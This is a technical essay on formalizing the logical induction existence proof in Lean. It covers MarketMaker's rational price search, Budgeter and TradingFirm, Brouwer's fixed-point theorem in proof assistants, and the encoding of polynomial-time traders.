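An exact fixed price can be irrational. For example, an order for 0.5 − p² shares has the fixed price √0.5, or about 0.7071. MarketMaker has to output rational prices, so on day n it accepts any prices at which the order is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. It searches the lists of rational prices for the sentences in the order and returns the first one that meets this bound.

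On day 3 the tolerance is 1/8, or 12.5 cents. Suppose the search tries p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 against the double-negation trader. The trader buys 0.1 shares of φ for 5 cents and sells 0.1 shares of ¬¬φ for 6 cents, which leaves it with a cent in cash. It gains most in an inconsistent world where φ is true and ¬¬φ is false. There it collects 10 cents on φ and owes nothing on ¬¬φ, so its total gain is 11 cents. This is below 12.5 cents, so the prices pass. They would fail on day 4, when the tolerance is 6.25 cents.

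The search always halts. An order that trades k sentences can have at most 2ᵏ different values at given prices, one for each way of making those sentences true or false. Each value varies continuously with the prices, so their maximum does too. The maximum is at most zero at the exact fixed point, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ in some region around that point. That region contains rational prices, and the search eventually reaches them.

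Over the first n days, the trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which is less than $1. This limit holds in every world, so whatever the deductive process, the trader's plausible net worths are bounded above and the trader does not exploit the market.

### Defensive forecasting

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues had used the same idea in the 2000s under the name "defensive forecasting". *Defensive forecasting* (2005) describes a game played in rounds. In each round, a player named Skeptic announces a continuous function S, which gives the size of Skeptic's bet for each possible forecast. Forecaster then announces a probability p for an event, and Reality decides the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p).

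Forecaster can prevent Skeptic's capital from growing. If S(p) = 0 for some p, Forecaster announces that p. Otherwise S has the same sign everywhere, by the intermediate value theorem, and Forecaster announces 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. This is the Fixed Point Lemma for a single sentence. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to many dimensions, where Forecaster chooses a point in the closed convex hull of the possible outcomes. If the outcomes are the corners of the price cube, this gives the full lemma. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea to a lemma of Levin's about tests of randomness and credits Akimichi Takemura with the first version for games, in 2004.

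Forecaster may announce any real number, so Skeptic gains nothing. MarketMaker's prices must be rational, so it allows small gains and needs a stronger form of continuity. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) requires only that Skeptic's gains be lower semicontinuous, so they can drop suddenly at particular forecasts. An order with such a drop could be harmless at one irrational price and profitable at every other price, and a search through rational prices would never end.

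Randomizing is an alternative to continuity. A forecaster facing the trader who switches abruptly at 50 cents could secretly toss a coin to choose between prices of 49.9 and 50 cents. If an ordinary sentence is true, the trader gains 50.1 cents at the lower price and loses 50 at the higher, an average gain of 0.05 cents. The average is the same if the sentence is false. But the coin toss does not help with χ, which is true at 49.9 cents and false at 50, so the trader profits at either price.

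### What a proof assistant would have to check

The Fixed Point Lemma needs no logic, and its Lean statement could mention only numbers and functions:

```
theorem exists_safe_prices {k : ℕ}
    (x : Fin k → (Fin k → ℝ) → ℝ)
    (hx : ∀ i, Continuous (x i)) :
    ∃ v : Fin k → ℝ, (∀ i, 0 ≤ v i ∧ v i ≤ 1) ∧
      ∀ w : Fin k → ℝ, (∀ i, 0 ≤ w i ∧ w i ≤ 1) →
        ∑ i, x i v * (w i - v i) ≤ 0
```

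Here `x i v` is the number of shares of sentence i that the trader orders at prices `v`, and `w` plays the role of the world. The proof uses only the fact that each share pays between $0 and $1, so the statement allows any payoffs in that range.

To apply the theorem, we must prove that expressible features are continuous. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. Today's prices are continuous functions of themselves, and constants and past prices do not vary. Mathlib already has proofs that sums, products and maxima preserve continuity. The remaining case is the safe reciprocal, which preserves continuity because its denominator is never below 1. MarketMaker tests prices with exact fractions, whereas Brouwer's theorem concerns real numbers, so a second induction must show that a formula has the same value in both number systems.

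A formal version could simplify the test. In the trader's best world, every share it bought pays out and every share it sold does not. Its largest possible gain is therefore the sum, over the k sentences, of

max(xᵢ(1 − vᵢ), −xᵢvᵢ).

For the double-negation trader on day 3 this gives 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, as before, without going through all 2ᵏ cases. If the file allows only worlds that obey the truth tables, the sum might overstate the gain, but it is still an upper bound.

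Formalization would also expose a small error in the paper. Garrabrant and colleagues define the support of an order as the sentences whose share count is not always zero, and say that a program can compute it by searching the formula for the sentences that occur in it. That search can also return sentences outside the support, such as one traded in the amount P₇(φ) − P₇(φ), which is always zero, or one whose price only affects the share count of another sentence. The proof works for any finite set that contains the support, so using the sentences listed in the order fixes the error.

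Finally, Lean requires a proof that the search ends. Its `Nat.find` function returns the smallest whole number with a given checkable property, given a proof that one exists. If we number the lists of rational prices, the halting argument above supplies that proof. The proof can use non-constructive axioms because Lean discards it when the program runs. Proving that MarketMaker is computable in the mathematical sense is a separate task. Mathlib's theory of computable functions includes an unbounded search operation that can be used for this.

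### Brouwer's theorem in proof assistants

The only substantial theorem in the argument is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It is number 36 in Freek Wiedijk's *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a list of theorems that all now have machine-checked proofs. John Harrison proved it in HOL Light, and Robert Himmelmann translated that proof for Isabelle's analysis library. According to *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, a challenge problem on Lean's website, there are also proofs in Coq (now Rocq) and in Lean, though the Lean proof is outside Mathlib.

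Metamath has a close relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem that would suit MarketMaker well. In *Reminder*, a thread started by Wheeler (2020), Thomas Brendan Leahy announced a proof of the Poincaré–Miranda theorem. Take k continuous functions on the k-dimensional unit cube. If, for each i, the ith function is never negative where the ith coordinate is 0 and never positive where that coordinate is 1, then all the functions are zero at some common point. The functions fix(v)ᵢ − vᵢ meet this condition because fix cannot lower a price of 0 or raise a price of 1, so they have a common zero, which is the fixed point MarketMaker needs.

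The main gap has been the lack of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in Mathlib. Mathlib does contain Banach's fixed-point theorem, but that applies only to maps that bring points closer together, and 2 − 3p moves them apart. Brendan Seamas Murphy had proved Brouwer's theorem in Lean 3 using homology, a branch of algebraic topology. In *Brouwer's theorem*, metakuntyyy (2024) proposed moving that proof to Lean 4. Murphy replied that the proof was already out of date with Mathlib when it was finished, and broke when updated. It also contained about ten thousand lines adapted from another project, and Mathlib's treatment of homology had since changed. Two experienced contributors recommended using the old proof as a blueprint and rewriting the code.

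Newer proofs avoid homology. *Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem* (Lyu, 2025) announces a Lean 4 proof based on a combinatorial theorem by Herbert Scarf. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) describes the full development, which has 4,768 lines and also proves that finite games have Nash equilibria. To prove the Nash result, the development extends Brouwer's theorem to products of simplices (generalized triangles). This extension covers the case MarketMaker needs, because the price cube is such a product. Each price v corresponds to the pair (v, 1 − v), and these pairs form a one-dimensional simplex.

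According to Lean's *Schauder fixed-point theorem*, by mid-2026 Mathlib contained part of the work on Sperner's lemma, a common route to Brouwer's theorem, and a proposed addition of Brouwer's theorem was in progress. Between May 26 and June 1, 2026, four entrants using AI provers each proved in Lean Schauder's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's to infinite-dimensional spaces. Someone formalizing MarketMaker would therefore not need to prove Brouwer's theorem from scratch, but might have to maintain a copy of an outside proof until Mathlib has its own.

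### Approximate prices without Brouwer's theorem

MarketMaker needs only approximate fixed points, which suggests stopping the proof before it reaches an exact one. In two dimensions, Sperner's lemma concerns a triangle cut into smaller triangles. The large triangle's corners have three different labels, and each point along an edge has the label of one of that edge's two ends. However we label the interior points, some small triangle has all three labels. *Sperner's Lemma and Brouwer's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Shapiro, 2015) uses this to prove Brouwer's theorem for triangles. In such proofs, the labels record which way the map moves each point. A small triangle with all three labels then contains points that the map moves in conflicting directions, so a continuous map can't move any of them far. Finer subdivisions lead to an exact fixed point in the limit.

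Taking the limit is the step that requires real numbers. *On the (in)equivalence of Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Sperner's lemma* (Minagawa, 2025) shows that in one dimension Sperner's lemma holds over the rationals, while Brouwer's theorem needs the completeness of the real numbers. For example, the order for 0.5 − p² shares has the adjustment map p + 0.5 − p², which sends rational prices to rational prices but has no rational fixed point. On a grid of tenths, though, the trader buys at 0.7 and sells at 0.8, so there must be a nearly fixed price around those values. At 0.7 the trader orders 0.01 shares and can gain at most 0.3 cents.

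With several sentences, a version of the argument designed for cubes would be more convenient. The proof in HOL Light and Isabelle follows Harold Kuhn, and a comment in Isabelle's source file describes a "big advantage" over the usual proof from Sperner's lemma. Kuhn's argument uses an ordinary grid that divides each price range into N equal steps. At every grid point, each sentence gets the label "up" if the adjustment map does not lower its price, or "down" if the map does not raise it. Where both labels are allowed, the sentence gets "up" at price 0 and "down" at price 1. Kuhn's lemma then provides a cube of side 1/N whose corners include both labels for every sentence.

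To turn this into a guarantee, we need to know how fast an order can change. Structural induction gives each formula a bound M on its size and a bound L on its rate of change. For a product of formulas with bounds M₁, L₁ and M₂, L₂, for example, the rate is at most M₁L₂ + M₂L₁. If M and L hold for all k share counts in an order, then at any corner of Kuhn's small cube the map moves each price by at most (L + 2)/N. A short calculation shows that the trader can gain at most

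k × max(1, M) × (L + 2)/N.

We can choose N large enough to make this at most 2⁻ⁿ. For the double-negation trader on day 3, k = 2, M = 1 and L = 2, so N = 64 is enough, and MarketMaker has at most 65² = 4,225 pairs of prices to test. This replaces the unbounded search with a finite one, and the proof uses only rational arithmetic.

In Lean, this would mean translating Kuhn's lemma from Isabelle or adapting the work of Lyu and Li, who prove explicit bounds on a grid in a simplex. With n coordinates and steps of 1/l, the points in one of their "rooms", the counterpart of Sperner's small triangles, differ by less than 2(n + 1)/l in each coordinate. But they handle products of simplices by embedding them in a larger simplex and rescaling on the way back, so someone would have to work out how much the rescaling magnifies errors. If the goal is only to prove that MarketMaker exists, it would be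 easier to import a finished proof of Brouwer's theorem. The grid argument is worth the extra work if the goal includes a bound on running time, although that bound would be enormous. An order that trades k sentences can require testing (N + 1)ᵏ price lists, which is more than 10¹⁸ for ten sentences even with N = 64.

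## Combining every trader into one and closing the construction

MarketMaker can set prices that one trader cannot exploit, but the logical induction criterion covers infinitely many traders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore combine them all into a single trader, TradingFirm, and hand its orders to MarketMaker. Adding up everyone's orders would not work. Suppose one trader gains a dollar a day from a badly priced sentence, while another always places the opposite orders and loses a dollar a day. Their orders cancel, so the total never gains anything and nothing makes MarketMaker correct the price. To prevent this, a subroutine called Budgeter makes sure that the losing trader eventually runs out of money.

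### Budgeter

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a positive whole number. On day n, let N(W) be the trader's net worth in the world W from its orders before that day, and let L(W) be the amount that today's order would lose in W. N(W) is already a fixed number, but L(W) depends on today's prices. Budgeter has two rules:

1. If the trader's net worth was −b or lower on some earlier day, in a world that was plausible on that day, Budgeter replaces today's order with zero.
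2. Otherwise it multiplies the order by the smallest value, over all worlds W plausible today, of 1/max(1, L(W)/(b + N(W))).

The quantity b + N(W) is the money the trader has left in W. For example, suppose the budget is $1, the trader's net worth is −$0.50 in the worst plausible world, and its order would lose $1 there. It has $0.50 left, the ratio is 2, and Budgeter halves the order. If the trader can cover its losses in every plausible world, the factor is 1 and the order is unchanged. When different worlds require different cuts, Budgeter makes the largest one. *Logical inductor construction*, IssaRice's reader's notes on the paper, gives the example of a trader with $10 whose order would lose $30 in one world and $50 in another. Budgeter cuts the order to a fifth, so it loses $6 or $10.

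The second rule never divides by zero. Every world that is plausible today was also plausible yesterday, because a deductive process never withdraws a theorem. If the trader had no money left in such a world, the first rule would already have applied.

The first rule takes effect on the day after any cut, which answers IssaRice's question about whether it ever does or is there only to keep the formula well defined. Both rules are based on a trader's original orders, and Budgeter cuts an order only if the full order would have taken the trader below −b. In the first example, the original orders come to −$1.50, so Budgeter shuts the trader down permanently the next day, even if the deductive process has by then ruled out the bad world. A budgeted trader therefore either places its full orders forever, or places them for a while, then at most one reduced order, and then nothing.

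Rejecting any order that a trader can't afford might be simpler, but it makes orders jump as prices vary, and MarketMaker may then have no price to find. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) restate the construction this way in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* and say that the change makes no difference. Suppose two traders have $1 each on day 2. One orders three shares of φ at any price, and the other sells one share. The first can afford its order only up to a price of 33⅓ cents. At or below that price, the two together buy two shares and gain at least $1.33 if φ is true. Above it, they sell one share and gain more than 33 cents if φ is false. Both gains exceed MarketMaker's tolerance on day 2, which is 25 cents, so its search would never end. Under Budgeter's rule, the first trader instead orders 1/p shares at any price p above 33⅓ cents, and the two orders cancel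 at a price of $1.

Budgeter's factor is also an expressible feature, because L(W) is built from the features in the order, b + N(W) is a positive rational number, and the formula has exactly the form of the safe reciprocal.

### Three properties of Budgeter

The rest of the construction uses three facts:

1. If the trader's net worth stays above −b in every plausible world up to and including day n, Budgeter leaves the day-n order unchanged.
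2. The budgeted trader's net worth is at least −b in every plausible world on every day.
3. If a trader exploits the market, then so does its budgeted version for some b.

For the first, the assumption means the first rule does not apply. It also gives N(W) − L(W) > −b in every world W plausible on day n, so L(W) is less than b + N(W). Every ratio is then below 1, so the factor is 1.

For the second property, let m be the first day on which the original trader's net worth is −b or lower in some plausible world. Before day m, Budgeter changes nothing and the net worth stays above −b. On day m, in any plausible world W where the original order would lose money, the factor is at most (b + N(W))/L(W), so the reduced order loses at most b + N(W) and the budgeted trader ends the day with at least −b. After day m it orders nothing, so its net worth cannot change in any world that remains plausible.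 If there is no such day m, the first property applies on every day.

The third property holds because an exploiting trader's plausible net worths have a lower bound. If −b is below that bound, then by the first property Budgeter never changes the trader's trades, so the budgeted trader exploits the market too.

### TradingFirm

Number the efficient traders 1, 2, 3 and so on. TradingFirm employs a copy of each trader for every budget, because it can't know in advance how much a trader may have to risk before its profits arrive. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b), and the weights add up to 1. Trader k joins on day k, and its orders before then count as zero. If B(k, b, n) is the budgeted order of that copy on day n, the firm's order is

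Fₙ = ∑ₖ ∑_b 2^−(k+b) · B(k, b, n).

On day 1 only trader 1 has joined. Suppose it orders three shares of φ whatever the price, and nothing is known about φ yet. At 50 cents a share, it would lose $1.50 if φ were false. The copy with a $1 budget therefore places two thirds of the order, and the other copies place it in full. The $1 copy has weight 1/4 and the others have 1/4 between them, so the firm orders 3 × (1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4) = 1.25 shares. At $1 a share, the possible loss is $3, so the copies with $1 and $2 budgets both cut back and the firm orders only 0.875 shares. If MarketMaker chooses 50 cents, Budgeter shuts down the $1 copy on day 2.

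A trading strategy must be a finite formula, but the sum runs over infinitely many traders and infinitely many budgets. Only n traders have joined by day n, so the sum over traders is finite each day. IssaRice asks why this delay is needed when the weights already shrink. The shrinking weights keep the firm's losses finite, but without the delay the firm's first order could mention infinitely many sentences.

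For the budgets, TradingFirm computes a number C larger than any amount one of these traders could have lost so far, whatever today's prices turn out to be. It finds C by bounding each part of a formula in terms of its smaller parts. By the first property, every copy with a budget above C places its full order, so the firm can merge those copies into one with weight 2^−(k+C). In the example, C = 4 is enough, and the copies with budgets above $4 have total weight 1/32.

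If any trader on the list exploits the market, then so does the firm. Suppose trader k does. Leaving out its first k − 1 days changes its net worth by a limited amount, so it still exploits the market, and by the third property so does its copy with some budget b. By the second property, every other copy, with trader number k′ and budget b′, can cost the firm at most b′ dollars times its weight. Together these losses are at most

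(∑ 2^−k′) × (∑ b′ · 2^−b′) = 1 × 2 = 2 dollars.

So in every plausible world,

firm's net worth ≥ 2^−(k+b) × (copy's net worth) − 2.

The copy's net worth is bounded below but not above, and the same is then true of the firm's.

### LIA

The full algorithm, LIA, alternates between the two subroutines. Each day, TradingFirm reads the earlier prices and writes an order, and MarketMaker reads that order and the earlier prices and sets today's prices:

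LIAₙ = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁), LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁).

This is not circular, because the firm's order is a formula in today's prices and TradingFirm can write it without knowing them.

If an efficient trader exploited LIA's prices, the firm would too, and the firm's net worth would have no upper bound. But MarketMaker keeps that net worth below $1 in every world. So no efficient trader exploits LIA, which means LIA is a logical inductor. Every deductive process therefore has a computable market that meets the criterion. The firm is far from efficient, since Budgeter has to go through truth tables, but MarketMaker's guarantee doesn't depend on how hard an order was to compute.

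The two bounds on the firm also limit each copy's gains to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For example, if trader 10's plausible losses from day 10 on always stay below $5, its gains from that day on never reach $98,304 (3 × 2¹⁵). For trader 100, with the same bound on losses, the limit is about 10³² dollars, so LIA's prices could stay bad for a very long time if only traders late in the list can correct them. The numbering of the traders is arbitrary, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that LIA's running time also depends on this numbering and on the order in which MarketMaker searches the rational numbers.

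Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present the algorithm as three definitions that refer to one another, for the combined trader, the prices and each trader's holdings. Lean accepts some mutual recursions, but here it is easier to build the whole price history one day at a time:

```
def history : ℕ → List BeliefState
  | 0     => []
  | n + 1 =>
    let past := history n
    past ++ [marketMaker (tradingFirm past) past]
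```

The paper states MarketMaker's guarantee for a trader chosen in advance, but the firm's orders depend on prices MarketMaker has already set in response to the firm. A formal file could instead state the guarantee for any sequences of orders and prices, assuming only that on each day n the order is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world at that day's prices. LIA's finished history satisfies this assumption by construction.

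### Slips and gaps in the written proof

The paper's proofs about Budgeter and TradingFirm contain three small slips. In the proof of the second property, one sum runs to day n but should stop at n − 1, and the next lines use the correct range. In the proof of the third property, the lower bound should be −b, not b. In the proof about the firm, two sums over the days i use the subscript n where they need i. All three are harmless because only the corrected formulas make sense and the rest of each argument uses them, but Lean would reject each one as written. IssaRice suspects that a simple induction could replace the paper's proof by contradiction of the second property. The argument above from the first bad day is about that simple, and it avoids the faulty sum.

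A less obvious problem is in how Budgeter computes its minimum over infinitely many worlds. The paper replaces each world with a finite version, in which every sentence outside a certain finite set is false, and takes the minimum over the finite versions that are plausible. Taken literally, this is a minimum over an empty set, because a plausible world makes either φ or ¬φ true for every φ and so makes infinitely many sentences true. The intended minimum is clearly over finite versions of plausible worlds. However, Mathlib defines the infimum of an empty set of real numbers as 0, so a literal translation could compile. Budgeter would then multiply every order by zero, the firm would never trade, and the mistake would show up only when someone failed to prove the first property. If worlds assign truth values only to atoms, the minimum runs over the rows of a finite truth table and the problem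 does not arise.

The set of plausible worlds is empty if the deductive process contradicts itself. To cover that case, the definition of Budgeter can include 1 among the values before taking the minimum. No value exceeds 1, so this has no effect when there are plausible worlds. When there are none, the minimum is 1, which leaves the order unchanged.

The merging of budgets also has a gap. The first property compares two orders only at the market's actual prices. TradingFirm uses it to replace one formula with another before today's prices exist, so the two must agree at every possible list of prices for today. They do, because C is a bound for every such list, but a formal file would have to prove this stronger version. The two formulas would still be different expressions with equal values, so the file should define the firm's order as the finite sum and prove as a theorem that the infinite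 sum has the same value.

A slightly different firm would avoid the infinite sum altogether. Let the copy of trader k with budget b join on day s, the larger of k and b. Until then, Budgeter tracks its orders on paper only. By day s the earlier prices are known, so the firm can add up the number of shares, A, that the copy would have bought or sold. It then gives the copy the fixed weight

2^−(k+b)/(1 + A).

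The copy's net worth on paper is at most A when it joins and never falls below −b, so it can lose at most b + A from then on. This is no more than b(1 + A), so its weighted loss is at most b × 2^−(k+b), as before, and the firm still loses at most $2 on all the copies together. A copy that exploits the market still does so after missing finitely many days. The firm's order on day n is a sum of n² terms. The proof uses Budgeter's first property only at actual prices.

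### Countable, computable and polynomial-time versions

Formalizing a proof can show that it needs fewer assumptions than its authors thought. *From Swap Axioms to Weighted Geometric Means* (2026) reports an example from a Lean project on automated market makers, which are exchanges that set prices by formula. An earlier version included an assumption related to path independence, but the formalization showed that the main theorem didn't need it.

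In the existence proof for logical inductors, the three properties of Budgeter, the $2 bound and MarketMaker's guarantee make no reference to running time, or even to computers. They prove a more general theorem, which could look like this in Lean:

```
theorem exists_unexploited
    (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) (hD : Monotone D)
    (T : ℕ → Trader) :
    ∃ P : ℕ → Sentence → ℚ,
      (∀ n φ, 0 ≤ P n φ ∧ P n φ ≤ 1) ∧
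      ∀ k, ¬ Exploits D (T k) P
```

Here `D` is any growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, and `T` is any list of traders. Neither has to be computable. The traders must form a list because the firm's weights must have a finite total.

Computability matters only for the prices. Suppose one program can write out trader k's order on day n, given k and n, and another can write out the sentences published by day n. Then every step of LIA is a finite computation, including MarketMaker's search, which always halts, so the resulting market is computable.

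The two versions differ for the family of all computable traders. There are only countably many programs, so the general theorem gives prices that no computable trader can exploit. For Peano arithmetic, however, such prices cannot be computable. The construction fails to give a computable market because no program can list all the computable traders without also including programs that run forever on some days.

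Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by using polynomial time limits. They list all pairs of a program and a polynomial f. On day n, the trader for a given pair runs its program for at most f(n) steps. If the program halts with a valid order, the trader places it. Otherwise, the trader orders nothing. Every trader on the list therefore produces an order, possibly empty, every day, and every polynomial-time trader appears at least once.

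The paper also says that every trader on the list runs in polynomial time. Proving this formally would require a bound on the time it takes to simulate a program and count its steps, but the existence theorem never uses this claim. IssaRice considers a cruder way of listing traders and objects that it would also include some inefficient ones. These would not affect the theorem, because a market that no trader on the longer list can exploit can't be exploited by any trader on the shorter one either. A formal proof needs only a computable list that includes every polynomial-time trader. That requirement is the only place the proof needs a definition of polynomial time.

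Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proves a similar theorem in another setting. A forecaster repeatedly announces a probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and gamblers bet against it. Each bet costs its expected payoff under the forecast, much as an order in logical induction costs its market price. For any countable collection of gamblers, there is a forecaster against whom none of them can make an infinite profit on a finite budget. Kosoy sets computational complexity aside, which supports the claim that the method does not depend on polynomial time. The proof would be a harder starting point for formalization, however, because the forecasts belong to an infinite-dimensional space, where Brouwer's theorem is not enough. Kosoy instead uses the more general Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem, and a second theorem to ensure that the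 forecasts depend measurably on past observations.

### Representing any logical inductor as a market of traders

LIA is one logical inductor, and others need not come from simulated traders. The post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* argues that such a market could always have produced their prices. Given a logical inductor with prices P, all the polynomial-time traders trade within budgets, and an added trader M places the opposite of their combined order. Purchases and sales then balance at the prices P.

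Without budgets, this argument would work for any prices, however bad. M loses whatever the others gain, so if a trader exploits P, M eventually goes bankrupt and the balance fails. The post argues that if P is a logical inductor, the others' gains are limited, so M can keep trading forever with a large enough budget. A comment below the post points out that LIA has no such trader. MarketMaker sets the prices and in effect takes the other side of the firm's orders. Adding M would turn this into a prediction market in which participants trade only with one another.

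The post's argument relies on the limit on each trader's gains to limit their combined gains. With infinitely many traders this can fail, because the individual limits could grow faster than the weights shrink. Choosing the weights after the limits are known fixes the gap. Each budgeted copy has limited gains at the prices P. If Budgeter never interferes with it, it places the same orders as an efficient trader with limited losses, which cannot have unlimited gains against a logical inductor. If Budgeter interferes, the copy places only finitely many orders. Let G be a limit on the gains of the copy of trader k with budget b. With weights of 2^−(k+b)/(1 + G), the combined gains stay below $1, and a budget of $1 is enough for M. The post leaves the budgets open, so this fix is consistent with its claim.

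The result is still weaker than it sounds, because it does not single out P. M opposes the others' order at every price, so purchases and sales balance at any prices as long as M can afford it. Singling out P would take something like a wealthy trader who buys whenever a price is below the one in P and sells whenever it is above. The repaired weights may also be impossible to compute, since they depend on everything each trader will ever gain. A formal version of the converse would therefore belong with the general theorem about lists of traders, which does not require anything to be computable.

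## Polynomial-time traders in a proof assistant

The existence proof uses polynomial time only to make a list that includes every efficient trader, but the theorems about behaviour depend on it more heavily. Most of their proofs describe a trader that would exploit a market that violated the theorem, and this contradicts the criterion only if the trader is efficiently computable. A proof on paper usually covers that condition in a clause, but in a proof assistant someone would have to write a program that outputs each day's order and prove that it runs in polynomial time.

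### One trader in full

The trader that arbitrages φ against ¬¬φ is more useful when it trades a new sentence each day. Let φₙ be "the nth digit of pi is a 7", and let dₙ be the price of ¬¬φₙ minus the price of φₙ on day n. The trader buys dₙ shares of φₙ and sells dₙ shares of ¬¬φₙ. As before, the two holdings cancel, leaving dₙ² dollars in cash.

After n days, the trader has d₁² + … + dₙ² dollars in every plausible world. This is never negative, so if the sum grew without limit, the trader would exploit the market. In a logical inductor the sum must therefore stay bounded, which means that the prices of φₙ and ¬¬φₙ approach each other. The argument uses only arithmetic and truth tables and would be short in Lean. To show that the trader is efficient, a formal file would also need:

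1. an encoding of sentences, features and orders as strings of symbols
2. a machine that receives the day number and writes a string
3. a proof that this string encodes the order described above
4. a polynomial that bounds the machine's steps on every day.

Sentences are fairly easy to define in Lean. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes nearly all the technical content of a logic textbook in Lean, with formulas as inductive types, the kind of tree used above for features. The encoding needs more care, because Mathlib's ready-made one produces enormous codes. It turns a list into a single number by pairing the first item with the code for the rest, and each pairing roughly squares the larger number. A list of ten zeros gets a code with 91 digits, and a list of thirty zeros gets one with about 95 million. This is harmless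 in computability theory, where running time doesn't matter, but no polynomial-time program could write such a code for an order with n terms.

A formalization can also go wrong in how it encodes the day number. Textbook definitions of polynomial time measure time against the length of the input, but the paper allows a trader time polynomial in n itself on day n. In binary, 1,000 has ten digits and a million has twenty, so a program limited to the square of its input length would get 100 steps on day 1,000 and only 400 on day one million. The formal definition should therefore give the trader a string of n marks, so that the input has length n. Otherwise the criterion would cover far fewer traders than the paper's does, and some of the theorems about behaviour could fail.

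### Combining programs

The theorem about φₙ and ¬¬φₙ holds for any sequence of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time. The trader runs that program first and builds its order from the output. If the program takes at most f(n) steps, it writes at most f(n) symbols, so building the order with time bound g adds at most g(f(n)) steps. With f(n) = n² and g(m) = m³, the total is at most n² + n⁶.

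Adding, multiplying or composing polynomials always gives another polynomial. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) gives this as a reason to study polynomial time instead of a stricter limit such as n². The algebra is easy to automate. *Machine-Checked Arithmetic Bit Complexity of the Kannan-Bachem Smith Normal Form* (2026) describes Lean rules that bound each function of two sizes n and b by a power of n + b + 2. For example, if two functions are each at most (n + b + 2)ᵈ, their sum is at most 2(n + b + 2)ᵈ, and so at most (n + b + 2)ᵈ⁺¹. The rules are deliberately crude, and one intermediate bound has degree 5,208. Degrees that large would suffice for a trader, because the criterion requires only that some polynomial bound exists.

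Loops need a further argument, because a loop can produce a result too long to write in polynomial time even if each step is fast. Doubling a one-symbol string n times, for instance, produces 2ⁿ symbols. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) therefore requires a polynomial bound on the size of each value that a loop produces. It first proves by induction that sizes stay polynomial and then that running times do. A formal proof about the trader in the convergence proof would need a similar size bound, because the trader computes its new holdings from its old ones and so repeats a similar step n times on day n. This is another reason to let features name and reuse intermediate results.

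Other traders wait for the deductive process to settle one sentence before betting on the next. The process may be too slow to run in full, so on day n such a trader simulates it for n steps and uses whatever it has output by then. The trader may receive a theorem long after the process outputs it, but the delay doesn't affect results about the limit. The file would need a universal machine, which can run any program from its code, and a proof that simulating a program takes only polynomially longer than running it directly.

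None of this would surprise a complexity theorist, but it is not easy to formalize. Lance Fortnow's post *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives an example from a classic proof about randomized algorithms. The proof combines polynomially many runs of a fast test, each on an input altered by bitwise XOR, into one test that accepts if any run does. Fortnow reports that Claude could formalize the probability argument without great difficulty. Proving that a Turing machine can do the combined test in polynomial time was much more complicated, although Fortnow calls this fact "painfully obviously true" and had left it out of an earlier account of the proof. Before the post appeared, OpenAI released a Lean proof of L = RL = BPL, a result about what randomness adds to computation with very little memory, and Fortnow added a note that readers should perhaps ignore the whole post.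 This kind of formalization is evidently possible, at least for an AI system that can write a great deal of code.

### The clocked list of traders

The paper's list of efficient traders pairs every machine with every polynomial time limit, and a machine that runs out of time makes no trades that day. A formal version could use a whole number k in place of the polynomial and set the limit on day n at nᵏ + k steps, since every polynomial stays below one of these limits.

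The existence theorem needs only two facts about this list. First, every efficient trader is on it, because the clock never interrupts the trader's machine if k is large enough. Second, a single program can compute all the orders, because every simulation stops and a program can check whether a string is a valid order.

Each trader on the list runs in polynomial time, but the program that runs the whole list does not, because the exponent k grows along the list. A diagonal argument shows that no other program could run the whole list in polynomial time either. Suppose a polynomial-time program could take i and n and compute the ith polynomial-time function at n. Then the function that computes the nth function at n and adds 1 would also run in polynomial time, so it would be on the list at some position j. Its value at j would then equal itself plus 1, which is impossible. In a formal file,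 we may therefore assume that traders can simulate any machine for a limited number of steps, but not that they can run any other trader to completion.

### What the libraries contain

Mathlib's theory of computable functions comes from work Mario Carneiro published in 2019. It starts from partial recursive functions, which are built from a few basic operations and may fail to halt. It includes a universal function that evaluates any of them from its code. Mathlib also translates these functions into Turing machines, and *Monodromy Computation Model* (2026) imports those translations for its own machine model. Mathlib therefore has nearly everything needed to show that LIA is computable.

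Mathlib has much less on running time. It defines what it means for a machine to compute a function in polynomial time, but for years its worked example was the identity function. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) reports that Mathlib defines no complexity classes, such as P or NP, and no resource-bounded reductions between problems.

Some projects leave out facts about computation even when running time plays no part. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks when an agent that learns a rule from a teacher can be certain that it no longer needs the teacher. The project's Lean code checks a learning procedure that identifies one of N candidate rules with at most N − 1 questions, and one step in a proof that no program can always find a suitable set of questions. Two other parts of the analysis remain on paper: the classical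 theorem that access to a source of answers A never suffices to solve the halting problem for programs that use A, and a construction showing that a solution to that halting problem would be enough to find the questions. Logical induction does not use programs with outside sources of answers, and Mathlib already contains the ordinary halting theorem, so these omissions would not obstruct a formalization of LIA. They do show that an author may leave a textbook theorem unformalized when formalizing it would mean building more of the underlying theory.

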